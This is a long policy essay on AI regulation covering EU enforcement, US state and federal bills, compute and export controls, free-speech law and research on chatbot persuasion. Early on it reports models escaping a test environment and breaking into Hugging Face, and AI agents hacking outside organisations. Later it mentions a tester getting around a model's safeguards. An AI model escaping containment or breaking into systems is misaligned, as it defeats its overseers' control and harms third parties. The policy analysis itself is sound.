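The chapter on general-purpose models kept its original dates. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to test models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

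The first hard case came up in July, before the powers began, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

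### American states and the White House

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the state's first bill on the most powerful models, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed a milder one, SB 53. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), states had moved from making developers liable for harm towards making them publish their safety plans, partly because of the fight over SB 1047. New York enacted its own law in December 2025. By October 2026 Illinois had one too, and all three laws covered safety plans and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California was still deciding how to carry out its law a year after passing it, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect its choices to affect other governments.

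The federal government spent much of 2025 trying to stop states from regulating AI. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. That June, Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that a Senate committee had rewritten it so that states would have to comply to get federal broadband money. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump signed an order telling the Attorney General to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law by order. New York's governor signed an AI law, the RAISE Act, about a week later.

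The administration changed course after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, reports that officials who had dismissed AI's security risks for months began to take them seriously. In late September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a safety agreement with the White House on independent audits and internal controls. The headline of Duball's report, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the agreement as morally binding. The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

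### Three bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on the most powerful AI models, but it has three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

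The FRONTIER Act is the oldest and the least prescriptive. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They introduced it on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after the draft, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. That version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. Trahan's revised bill drops that provision and sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

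Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. Its three sponsors, one of them a Republican, published the draft about two weeks after releasing an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

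The SAFE AI Act would allow emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. If it became law on January 1, 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, five years and seven months after ChatGPT's release. The Radio Act came six years and four months after KDKA began broadcasting. Congress could therefore still act slightly faster on AI than it did on radio, but only if it passed the bill almost immediately.

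### A cloned voice and a law from 1991

The fastest US response on record relied on an existing law. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in a cloned Biden voice. Eighteen days later the FCC ruled that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 covered such calls. The Act forbids most calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent, and the FCC decided that an AI-generated voice is artificial. Anyone who receives an illegal call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law on purpose.

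Some of the work came before the incident, as it had with the Titanic and the Act of 1912. The FCC had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023.

The ruling restricts AI calls made without the recipient's consent, even if they are honest. It does not address deception, so a dishonest call can be lawful under the same Act if the recipient has agreed to it. Eight months after the New Hampshire calls, the FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant who commissioned them, $6 million under a different law against falsifying the number that appears on the recipient's phone. A state jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. As of February 2026, a Senate bill aimed directly at using AI to impersonate people for fraud had not advanced beyond introduction, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

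Since then, two Supreme Court decisions have made rulings like the FCC's less secure. In June 2024, *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A year later, *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* dealt with fax advertising under the same 1991 Act. The FCC had ruled that the Act did not cover faxes received through an online service, and the lower courts had treated that ruling as binding. The Court held, six to three, that a trial judge in a private lawsuit must interpret the statute independently, and must respect the agency's view but is not bound by it.

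A company sued over an AI voice can now argue in any trial court, even years after the FCC's ruling, that the FCC was wrong. It would probably lose, because a cloned voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word, but a judge could have reached that conclusion without the FCC. Agency rulings are most vulnerable when they stretch the wording of old statutes. A month after *McLaughlin*, a federal judge in Illinois held that a text message was not a "telephone call" under part of the Act, although the FCC had treated texts as calls since 2003. Other judges have sided with the FCC. Hoover's frequency assignments also relied on a broad reading of an old statute, and they collapsed after the government prosecuted Zenith for ignoring them and lost.

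### Seven models and one state law

People who say law cannot keep up with AI often point to how quickly developers release new models. One can compare the timing of Anthropic's releases with the progress of SB 53, the California law that covers the company.

| Stage of SB 53 | Date | Claude models released since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 7 January 2025 | |
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 (the same day) |
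| In force | 1 January 2026 | Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 |

California took less than a year to move a bill from introduction to enforceable law, and Anthropic released seven models in that time. Four of them came after July 2025, when the bill's author added the duty to publish safety plans. Europe was slower. Its duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Between those dates Anthropic released at least seven models, including Mythos, which it first gave only to selected organisations. The Commission had proposed the AI Act before Anthropic first released Claude to the public.

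These counts matter less than they seem to, because SB 53 applies to whatever large models a developer releases. Anthropic could not escape it by replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, just as a station could not escape the Radio Act by changing its programmes. New models cause two narrower problems. A company may withdraw a model before an official finishes investigating it, and a law that defines its targets by a technical measurement can stop covering the models it was meant for.

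### Do detailed laws age badly?

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, argues in Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) that laws should regulate how powerful companies behave and avoid technical definitions, because lawmakers "tend to define tomorrow in terms of what is known today". His model is the Telecommunications Act of 1996, in which Congress told the FCC to open markets that established companies controlled. Congress did not try to predict where digital technology would go, and left the FCC to work out how to open those markets in more than 100 rulemakings and other actions. For AI, Wheeler would have an expert agency first make the big companies deal fairly with competitors who need their chips, computing power and models, and only then audit safety and enforce other protections.

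The 1991 telephone law supports his view on drafting, because it contains both kinds of wording. "Artificial or prerecorded voice" describes what the person who answers the phone hears, and it still fitted more than thirty years later. The law also restricts calls made with an automatic dialling system, which Congress defined by a component, a random or sequential number generator. Callers switched to other equipment, and in 2021 the Supreme Court held that the definition does not cover systems without such a generator.

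Europe's record is mixed. The 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, the mistake Wheeler warns about, and negotiators had to add one midway through. But the high-risk rules mostly describe uses, such as sorting job applications by computer, which employers did in 2021 and still do. Those rules are late because standards bodies and national governments did not finish their work. A law about conduct would also need officials and guidance.

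Rules about conduct also need someone to be responsible for that conduct. If a model breaks into another company's computers without anyone telling it to, a hacking law that requires intent may not apply to the developer. The SAFE AI Act would cover such cases by holding developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Wheeler admits that his example had disappointing results, because broadcast ownership became more concentrated after 1996. His proposal is mainly about competition, so, like Coase's market in frequencies, it could fully succeed without preventing false broadcasts.

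Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, doubts that Congress needs to act much. In *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies* (2024), she argues that Congress writes new laws only for technologies with no precedent, such as nuclear weapons in 1946. Otherwise, existing statutes are extended to cover them, as the Copyright Act of 1976 has been for the training of AI models. Members of Congress act when the public raises an alarm, which it seldom does about technology. Meanwhile, users, journalists and investors put pressure on companies directly. In 2007 Facebook introduced Beacon, which told users' friends what they had bought on other websites. Almost 70,000 people signed a petition, and within weeks Facebook let users turn it off.

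The table partly supports her view. The FCC's ruling is the strongest argument for relying on old statutes, and after four years Congress had still not regulated the most powerful models. Pressure without legislation also led to the White House agreement, five months after Mythos. But the companies have only promised the audits, and no law penalises a company that misses the deadline.

Beacon is also a poor guide to dealing with falsehood, because it annoyed Facebook's own users, who could leave. The voters who heard the fake Biden voice were not customers of whoever made it, and Brinkley's patients, who were his customers, had no complaint until his treatments failed them. Old law has gaps as well. The 1991 Act covers a cloned voice on the telephone but not the same recording posted online, and no older statute required AI developers to publish safety plans.

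Kreps thought regulators would have trouble finding any threshold at which an AI system becomes too dangerous. Legislators chose one anyway, the amount of computation used to train a model, and *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) criticizes that choice. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to one forecast that Lindsey cites, the price of 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. Powerful models would have fallen outside the law as training became cheaper. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold but could not have lowered the cost threshold. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 took about 3 per cent of the operations in SB 1047's threshold, yet on one test it outscored leading models released a few months earlier.

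Lindsey thinks this repeats old mistakes. Congress passed a steamboat safety law in 1838 that required inspectors to make sure boilers were safe, but it didn't define "safe" and let local judges appoint the inspectors. In 1852 Congress passed a stricter law 33 days after a fatal wreck, but local officials still enforced it. The steamboat *Sultana* exploded in 1865 with a badly repaired boiler and far too many passengers, probably killing more than 1,700 people. Congress created a national inspection service in 1871. Britain made the opposite mistake in 1865, when it required someone to carry a red flag ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle and set a speed limit of four miles an hour. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind, but the law also applied to light motor cars until 1896.

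One of these laws was too vague and another too rigid, so almost any first attempt will resemble one of them. SB 1047 never took effect, so its flaws are predictions. Still, later legislators fixed the flaw that Lindsey documents best. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but replaced the cost of training with the developer's revenue, which does not fall when chips get cheaper. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The federal draft behind the FRONTIER Act also used revenue, with a lower floor of $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

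SB 53 and the EU AI Act did not settle who sets the safety standard. Under SB 53, developers write their own safety plans, much as each steamboat inspector in 1838 decided what counted as safe. The EU has a central office for general-purpose models but leaves most enforcement on high-risk uses to national authorities. That decentralized enforcement has lagged, as it did with steamboats.

It took 33 years to get from the first attempt at a steamboat law to one that worked, and Britain's red flag law lasted 31 years. Legislators have revised AI laws much sooner, though in Europe mainly to delay them. The US Federal Radio Commission, created in 1927, could correct its first plan on its own because every station's licence expired within months. The European Commission needed a new regulation from Parliament and the member states to change a date in the AI Act, and it got one six days before the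 original date.

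## Whether AI has a point of control like the spectrum

Some people who doubt that governments can control AI say that software has nothing like the frequencies that the Federal Radio Commission could withhold. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. When people use a model over the internet, inspectors have no stock to count or warehouse to visit.

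A finished AI model has no point of control like the spectrum, but training one does. Developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. These chips and the machine time on them, known as compute, are expensive, and only a few companies can make the chips. Compute is therefore a scarce resource that a government can ration, but rationing it does little about false content.

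Because spectrum was scarce, radio regulators had only a few broadcasters to oversee. Regulators could identify them, they had to stay in one place, and their permission to operate could lapse. The possible points of control for AI compare as follows.

| Point of control | Few? | Identifiable? | Fixed in place? | Permission that can lapse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio stations, about 1930 | About 600 in the country | Yes | Yes, though a new one could open in Mexico | Yes, every three months |
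| Advanced chips and data centres | Few chip makers, many buyers | Large sites are, single chips often aren't | Data centres are, chips can be resold | Only for some exports |
| Leading AI developers | Three clear leaders in the US, several others there and in China | Yes | Largely, but a model is easy to copy | Not by statute |
| Cloud companies and app stores | A few large ones, many small | Yes | Their users can be anywhere | No |
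| People running published models | No limit | Mostly not | No | No |

### The case for controlling compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) made the best-known early argument for regulating AI through computing power. Officials can detect a large training run because it needs thousands of chips in one place and a lot of electricity. Sellers can refuse to hand over chips, whereas it is much harder to keep people away from data, algorithms or a trained model. Officials can also measure computing power and check companies' reports of it. A few firms dominate several steps of the supply chain, including chip design, fabrication, and the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A government with influence over those firms can see who is building advanced AI and affect who gets to build it.

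In 1930, engineers could locate a radio transmitter with a rotating aerial, and the argument that data centres can be detected is similar. A data centre is even harder to hide than a radio mast, and much harder to move.

But two companies can run data centres side by side without interfering with each other, so no official needs to choose between them. Chips are scarce in the way Coase said nearly everything is, and buyers get them by paying. A government that rations chips has to justify it on other grounds, usually national security.

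A chip also keeps working after it is sold, and its owner needs no further permission to run it, whereas Brinkley needed a new licence every three months. Some researchers have proposed chips that would shut down unless someone periodically renewed a digital licence, which would be the closest equivalent to radio's system. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that if a single company or country owned that mechanism, it could entrench the firms that already dominate the market and make everyone else dependent on them. The paper also quotes an earlier warning that compute controls could serve to "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". It proposes that the rules themselves expire unless lawmakers renew them.

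### Cheaper training

Like California's law, the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act set its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). That threshold is fixed, while developers are learning to get the same ability from less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. It warns that if this continues, one consumer graphics card could eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and control through compute would stop working.

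A good consumer graphics card running for a year can do roughly 10²¹ operations, 100,000 times fewer than the 10²⁶ threshold. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would come within reach of that card in about ten and a half years. If the compute needed falls sixtyfold a year, that would take less than three years. These rough estimates are probably too short, because they ignore the card's limited memory and assume that progress doesn't slow. Still, the longer one is only about the time from KDKA's first broadcast to the court's ruling against Brinkley.

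A developer can also get around a training threshold without waiting, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists ways to do it. A model can become more capable by using more computation on each answer, which adds nothing to its training total. Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, gives comparable ability with much less computation. Fine-tuning, or further training on a special subject, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used in the original training.

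None of this helps a developer build the best model in the world, which still takes enormous amounts of compute. A compute threshold can keep covering the most advanced models for years while models below it gain abilities that alarmed people when they were new.

### Published weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Everyone who downloads it has the whole model, and nobody has a list of who they are. A government would have to find every copy to recall it.

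How much this matters depends on how good open-weight models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each major open-weight model's release a publicly available proprietary model had first matched its score on a common index. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 was 95.

Two more open models came out late in 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, was 64 days behind the frontier at release. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind. By 3 December Kimi's score of 337 was 93 days behind the frontier, which Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a similar lag of about 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate is less favorable to open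 models than Raschka's figure for Kimi.

So if a government restricts a new model because of what it can do, it can expect anyone with suitable hardware to have something comparable within about two to six months. That delay may be useful, for example to give companies time to fix software that the new model could break into. It is much shorter than the delays radio regulators achieved, since a broadcaster who lost his American licence could not get another by waiting. The gap is also measured against models on public sale, and developers may have had stronger ones in private for some time.

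The United States can do only so much alone, because the better of the two late releases is Chinese. Kimi is about three months ahead of Ergo, its best American rival. If Congress had banned American companies from publishing weights in October, people would have lost access to Ergo but still had Kimi. Mozilla reports that in the summer of 2026 Washington "debated a ban and declined it". Brinkley had to build a station close enough for Americans to hear, but a downloaded model runs without a signal from abroad.

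### Chips bound for China

The United States has more influence over foreign developers through the chips they use. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, though not consistently. A rule from earlier in 2026 let Nvidia sell China some advanced chips, capped at half of each chip's American sales. That would allow nearly 900,000 H200-class chips, about twice what Chinese factories were likely to make that year, according to an article in Lawfare.

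Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries and use them over the internet. BIS (2026) announced a rule against this on 15 November, which took effect four days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The same applies to anyone who later moves the chips or changes their use, and to American chips inside a foreign-made machine. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American buyers there.

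"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each. At 16 bits, the usual precision for this purpose, 12 million units is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 760 H200s. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, these chips would do about 10²⁵ operations in a year. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's law and about three times what it took to train DeepSeek R1. A Chinese company that stayed under the limit could therefore train a model like R1 at one foreign data centre in about four months, but could not train a leading model there in any useful time.

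The rule adds up the capacity of data centres linked as a single network, which makes it harder to split a large order into small ones. It also depends on exporters knowing who their customers are. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through the company Megaspeed, and that he said he had been unaware of the diversion. The FRC did not have to worry about stations secretly reselling their frequencies in another country.

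The same rule formally abolished a control on model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. The US government now has a general system for controlling hardware but not models.

### Eighteen days without Fable

The US government has nonetheless forced a company to withdraw two models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations, according to DW. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national's access, including that of its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). This was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

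The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). A model that people reach through its developer's own servers is easier to shut off than a radio station. Brinkley, by comparison, stayed on the air for nine months after the FRC notified him of its charges.

The government issued the order because of concerns about hacking. A tester had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said this made the model usable as a cyber weapon. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The government did not act against those models, which included OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It was also fighting Anthropic in court over a separate decision to label the company a risk to military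 supply chains, so some critics saw the order as retaliation.

The legal basis was weak. Export law covers the release of controlled technology to a foreigner, and someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and that BIS had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The letter also cited a provision on military intelligence in certain countries, but the letter applied to all foreigners. Commerce could argue that a foreign laboratory might distil the model by asking it enough questions, but the rules on giving software to foreigners inside the United States exempt finished programs, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct their source code. A user sued on 23 June, and the government lifted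 the order a week later.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and said that the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the government now in effect licenses the leading models, although an executive order of 2 June said that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing. The Center opposes Trump, but R Street, a think tank from the other side of politics, also calls the Fable order the kind of preclearance the executive order had ruled out.

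Hoover's frequency assignments had similarly weak legal authority, and they held until a company with little to lose defied them. The leading AI developers have much to lose by angering the government, so this arrangement could last longer than its legal basis would lead one to expect.

### Clouds and app stores

When Anthropic withdrew the two models, it also asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to LBC. Many companies use AI models through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and most people install apps through Apple or Google. A government can give orders to these companies even if the developer is abroad.

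Congress has used this method once. A law of April 2024 prohibited app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The Court accepted the government's concern about China collecting Americans' data, which was unrelated to whether the videos were true. Apple and Google removed the app for a few weeks, then restored it after Trump promised not to enforce the law. Restricting the app through app stores was effective, but it depended on the president's willingness to enforce the law.

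An app store has no power over a model that someone runs at home. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. Such a phone could also run a small model that writes false health advice.

### The best model and a convincing lie

All these controls work best on large, new models, because those need the most chips, the biggest companies and the largest data centres. They therefore suit a government worried about hacking or biological weapons, where the danger comes from what only the best models can do. They are less useful against false statements, which smaller or older models can also produce.

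For example, the magician who made the January 2024 robocall in Biden's voice said the recording took him less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. A compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not have covered the service he used. He could have made the same recording even if every leading laboratory had stopped work that month.

Restricting frontier training could still reduce some kinds of deception. Better models may be more persuasive, make fewer revealing mistakes, and run whole campaigns without supervision. But they may also make fewer factual errors, in which case restricting them would leave people using less accurate models. Older models would remain available either way. After 1931 the FRC could be confident that Brinkley's talks no longer reached Kansas from KFKB, but nobody can withdraw the Llama models of 2024.

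Brinkley himself needed the scarce resource, but people who use AI to deceive usually do not. Developers need chips and mostly have no wish to deceive the public, while a deceiver needs only a phone or a cheap subscription. Developers can refuse requests for help with deception and close the accounts of people who make them, and a government could require this of companies that host their own models. That requirement would reach careless users but not anyone prepared to download an open model.

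### Licences for models

When Altman proposed his licensing agency to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, he suggested requiring licenses for models that could help create new biological agents or that could persuade people and manipulate their beliefs. The second criterion would have brought misinformation under the licensing system. It would also have been very hard to apply, because a model that explains things well persuades people too.

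IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, told the same hearing that Congress should regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Others objected that licences protect whoever already holds them. The history of radio supports that worry, since most of the stations the FRC closed in 1928 were small. But few small companies train models near 10²⁶ operations, so a high threshold would exempt most of them until training became cheaper.

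Later proposals have mostly used computation to decide who is covered. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the 2023 hearing, introduced a bill in 2025 that would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, decide which models are safe enough to release.

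The MONITOR Act comes closest to radio's system because it would require approval before release, with independent organisations doing the testing. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as formalising what the Trump administration already does. That would at least give companies a procedure and something definite to challenge, which Anthropic lacked in June. The Center for American Progress wants any such power to be temporary, public and open to review by judges. It warns that a president could otherwise secretly give one party's national committee a new model before an election and deny it to the other's.

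A regulator also needs the staff and tools to do its work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI must evaluate a model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline. If CAISI fell behind, developers could release models before it finished evaluating them. The FRC could check most applications against a map of stations and frequencies, but nobody has an equally reliable way to tell whether a model is dangerous.

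Approval before release also differs from a radio licence in its timing, since the FRC judged Brinkley on what he had already broadcast. A model that passes a test before release needs no renewal unless the law requires one, and refusing renewal could not withdraw a model whose weights are already public. An AI regulator would therefore have to make its main decision before release, when it has the least evidence, using the kind of advance scrutiny that the court in Brinkley's case called censorship. The courts may still allow it, because the regulator would be examining what a model can do rather than a script.

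### The First Amendment without scarcity

The Supreme Court has refused to extend *Red Lion*, which relied on the scarcity of frequencies, to media without the same shortage.

The clearest contrast is *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, decided five years later, in 1974. A Florida law gave any candidate attacked by a newspaper the right to free space for a reply, much as the FCC's rules did for broadcasting. Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the state legislature, demanded the space and the Miami Herald refused. His lawyers argued that few people could afford to start a competing newspaper, so a handful of owners controlled what readers saw. The Court unanimously struck down the law without mentioning *Red Lion*, holding that the government may not tell editors what to print, however concentrated the industry has become.

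Cable television is the best precedent for regulation based on a chokepoint other than spectrum. In 1994 the Court held that the scarcity argument did not apply to cable, but noted that a cable company controls the single wire into a subscriber's home. Three years later, by five votes to four, it upheld a law that made cable companies carry local broadcast stations. A private bottleneck can therefore justify some regulation if the rule does not depend on the content of the speech. It would be hard to argue that a chatbot company controls such a bottleneck, since a user who dislikes one chatbot can open another in seconds.

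In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the government cited broadcasting cases to defend a law against sending indecent material to minors over the internet. The Court replied that the internet could "hardly be considered a 'scarce' expressive commodity". In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority reasoned that a platform choosing what to show acts somewhat like an editor, and that a state may not interfere to change the balance of opinions. Both decisions would be obstacles to Carr's proposal to apply the public interest standard to people who broadcast online.

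These cases protect people and companies who speak, but whether they protect what a model writes is unsettled. A developer can argue that its choices in training a model resemble an editor's, and that users have their own right to receive information. But nobody at the company chose or even saw the particular sentence the model wrote. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised this issue in *Moody*, asking whether a platform that lets an AI tool decide what counts as hateful has made an expressive choice at all. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered the question in a lawsuit by a mother who blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, though she let the company rely on its users' rights.

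Whether publishing weights is protected speech is a separate question. The digital rights group EFF, which fought export controls on encryption software in the 1990s, says those cases established that code is speech and that the same principle protects access to AI models. The precedent is a little weaker than that. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that code is speech, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed its rules before they ruled. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A model's weights are billions of numbers that no person wrote and hardly anyone can read, so a judge could accept that decision and still rule against a developer who published them.

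Controls on chips face few of these problems because selling a processor is ordinary trade and the rules apply whatever the buyer wants to say with it. A licence that depended on whether a model told the truth would be much harder to defend. Shuler lost his station partly because he could not prove his accusations, but without scarcity, a government would need a new legal argument to treat an AI company the same way. The Court has rejected most of the arguments that governments have tried on newspapers and the internet.

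## Rules on false AI-made content

Without a scarce resource like radio frequencies to allocate, a government would find it hard to make an AI company's right to operate depend on truthfulness. It can still regulate particular kinds of content, as Congress did with radio advertising and as many governments now do. How strict such rules should be depends partly on how much harm false AI-made content does. Researchers have measured that harm much better in experiments than in elections.

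### How persuasive chatbots are

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a set position, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9.4 points compared with a control group. More than a third of the effect of talking to OpenAI's model GPT-4o remained a month later. A 200-word message from an AI model was about a third less effective than a conversation with one.

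Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model to persuade could matter more than its size. Such training raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weights model, from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger version of GPT-4o. Training Llama 8B took less than a hundredth of the computation at which California's law begins to apply, so a compute threshold like that one would not cover it.

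The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and much of it was wrong. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but changed no more minds. The inaccuracy looks like a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly, and a rule that made chatbots accurate might leave them just as persuasive.

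*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the chatbots moved them by 4.6 points more. This advantage disappeared when the researchers held a chatbot to a debater's pace, about 50 words every minute and a half. In another test, chatbots were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

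In all these experiments, the researchers paid the participants and chose the topic. Few voters start such conversations themselves. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports a Pew finding that 8 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. More than three times that share regularly listened to Father Coughlin in the 1930s.

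### What circulated in 2025 and 2026

Nobody knows what share of false content online comes from AI. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) draws on 112 AI-made or AI-altered items from January 2025 to March 2026. Together they had tens of millions of views, but a collection of known cases can't show how common such items are.

For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues used new accounts in August 2026 to search Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and collected the posts that the platforms recommended. They checked 400 of these posts by hand and found 43 deepfakes (11 per cent), which they defined as realistic images or videos that could pass for genuine. Half of the deepfakes in the study with known view counts had at least 160,000 views. The 11 per cent rate applies only to posts that the platforms recommended on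 tense subjects. It may also be too low, because the researchers counted a post only if they could see clear signs that it was artificial.

American campaigns used AI heavily in the 2026 midterm elections. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 164 political advertisements made or enhanced with AI by September, up from 33 in May. According to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), campaigns had spent $187 million promoting such advertisements by the end of the elections, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and 90 per cent of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups.

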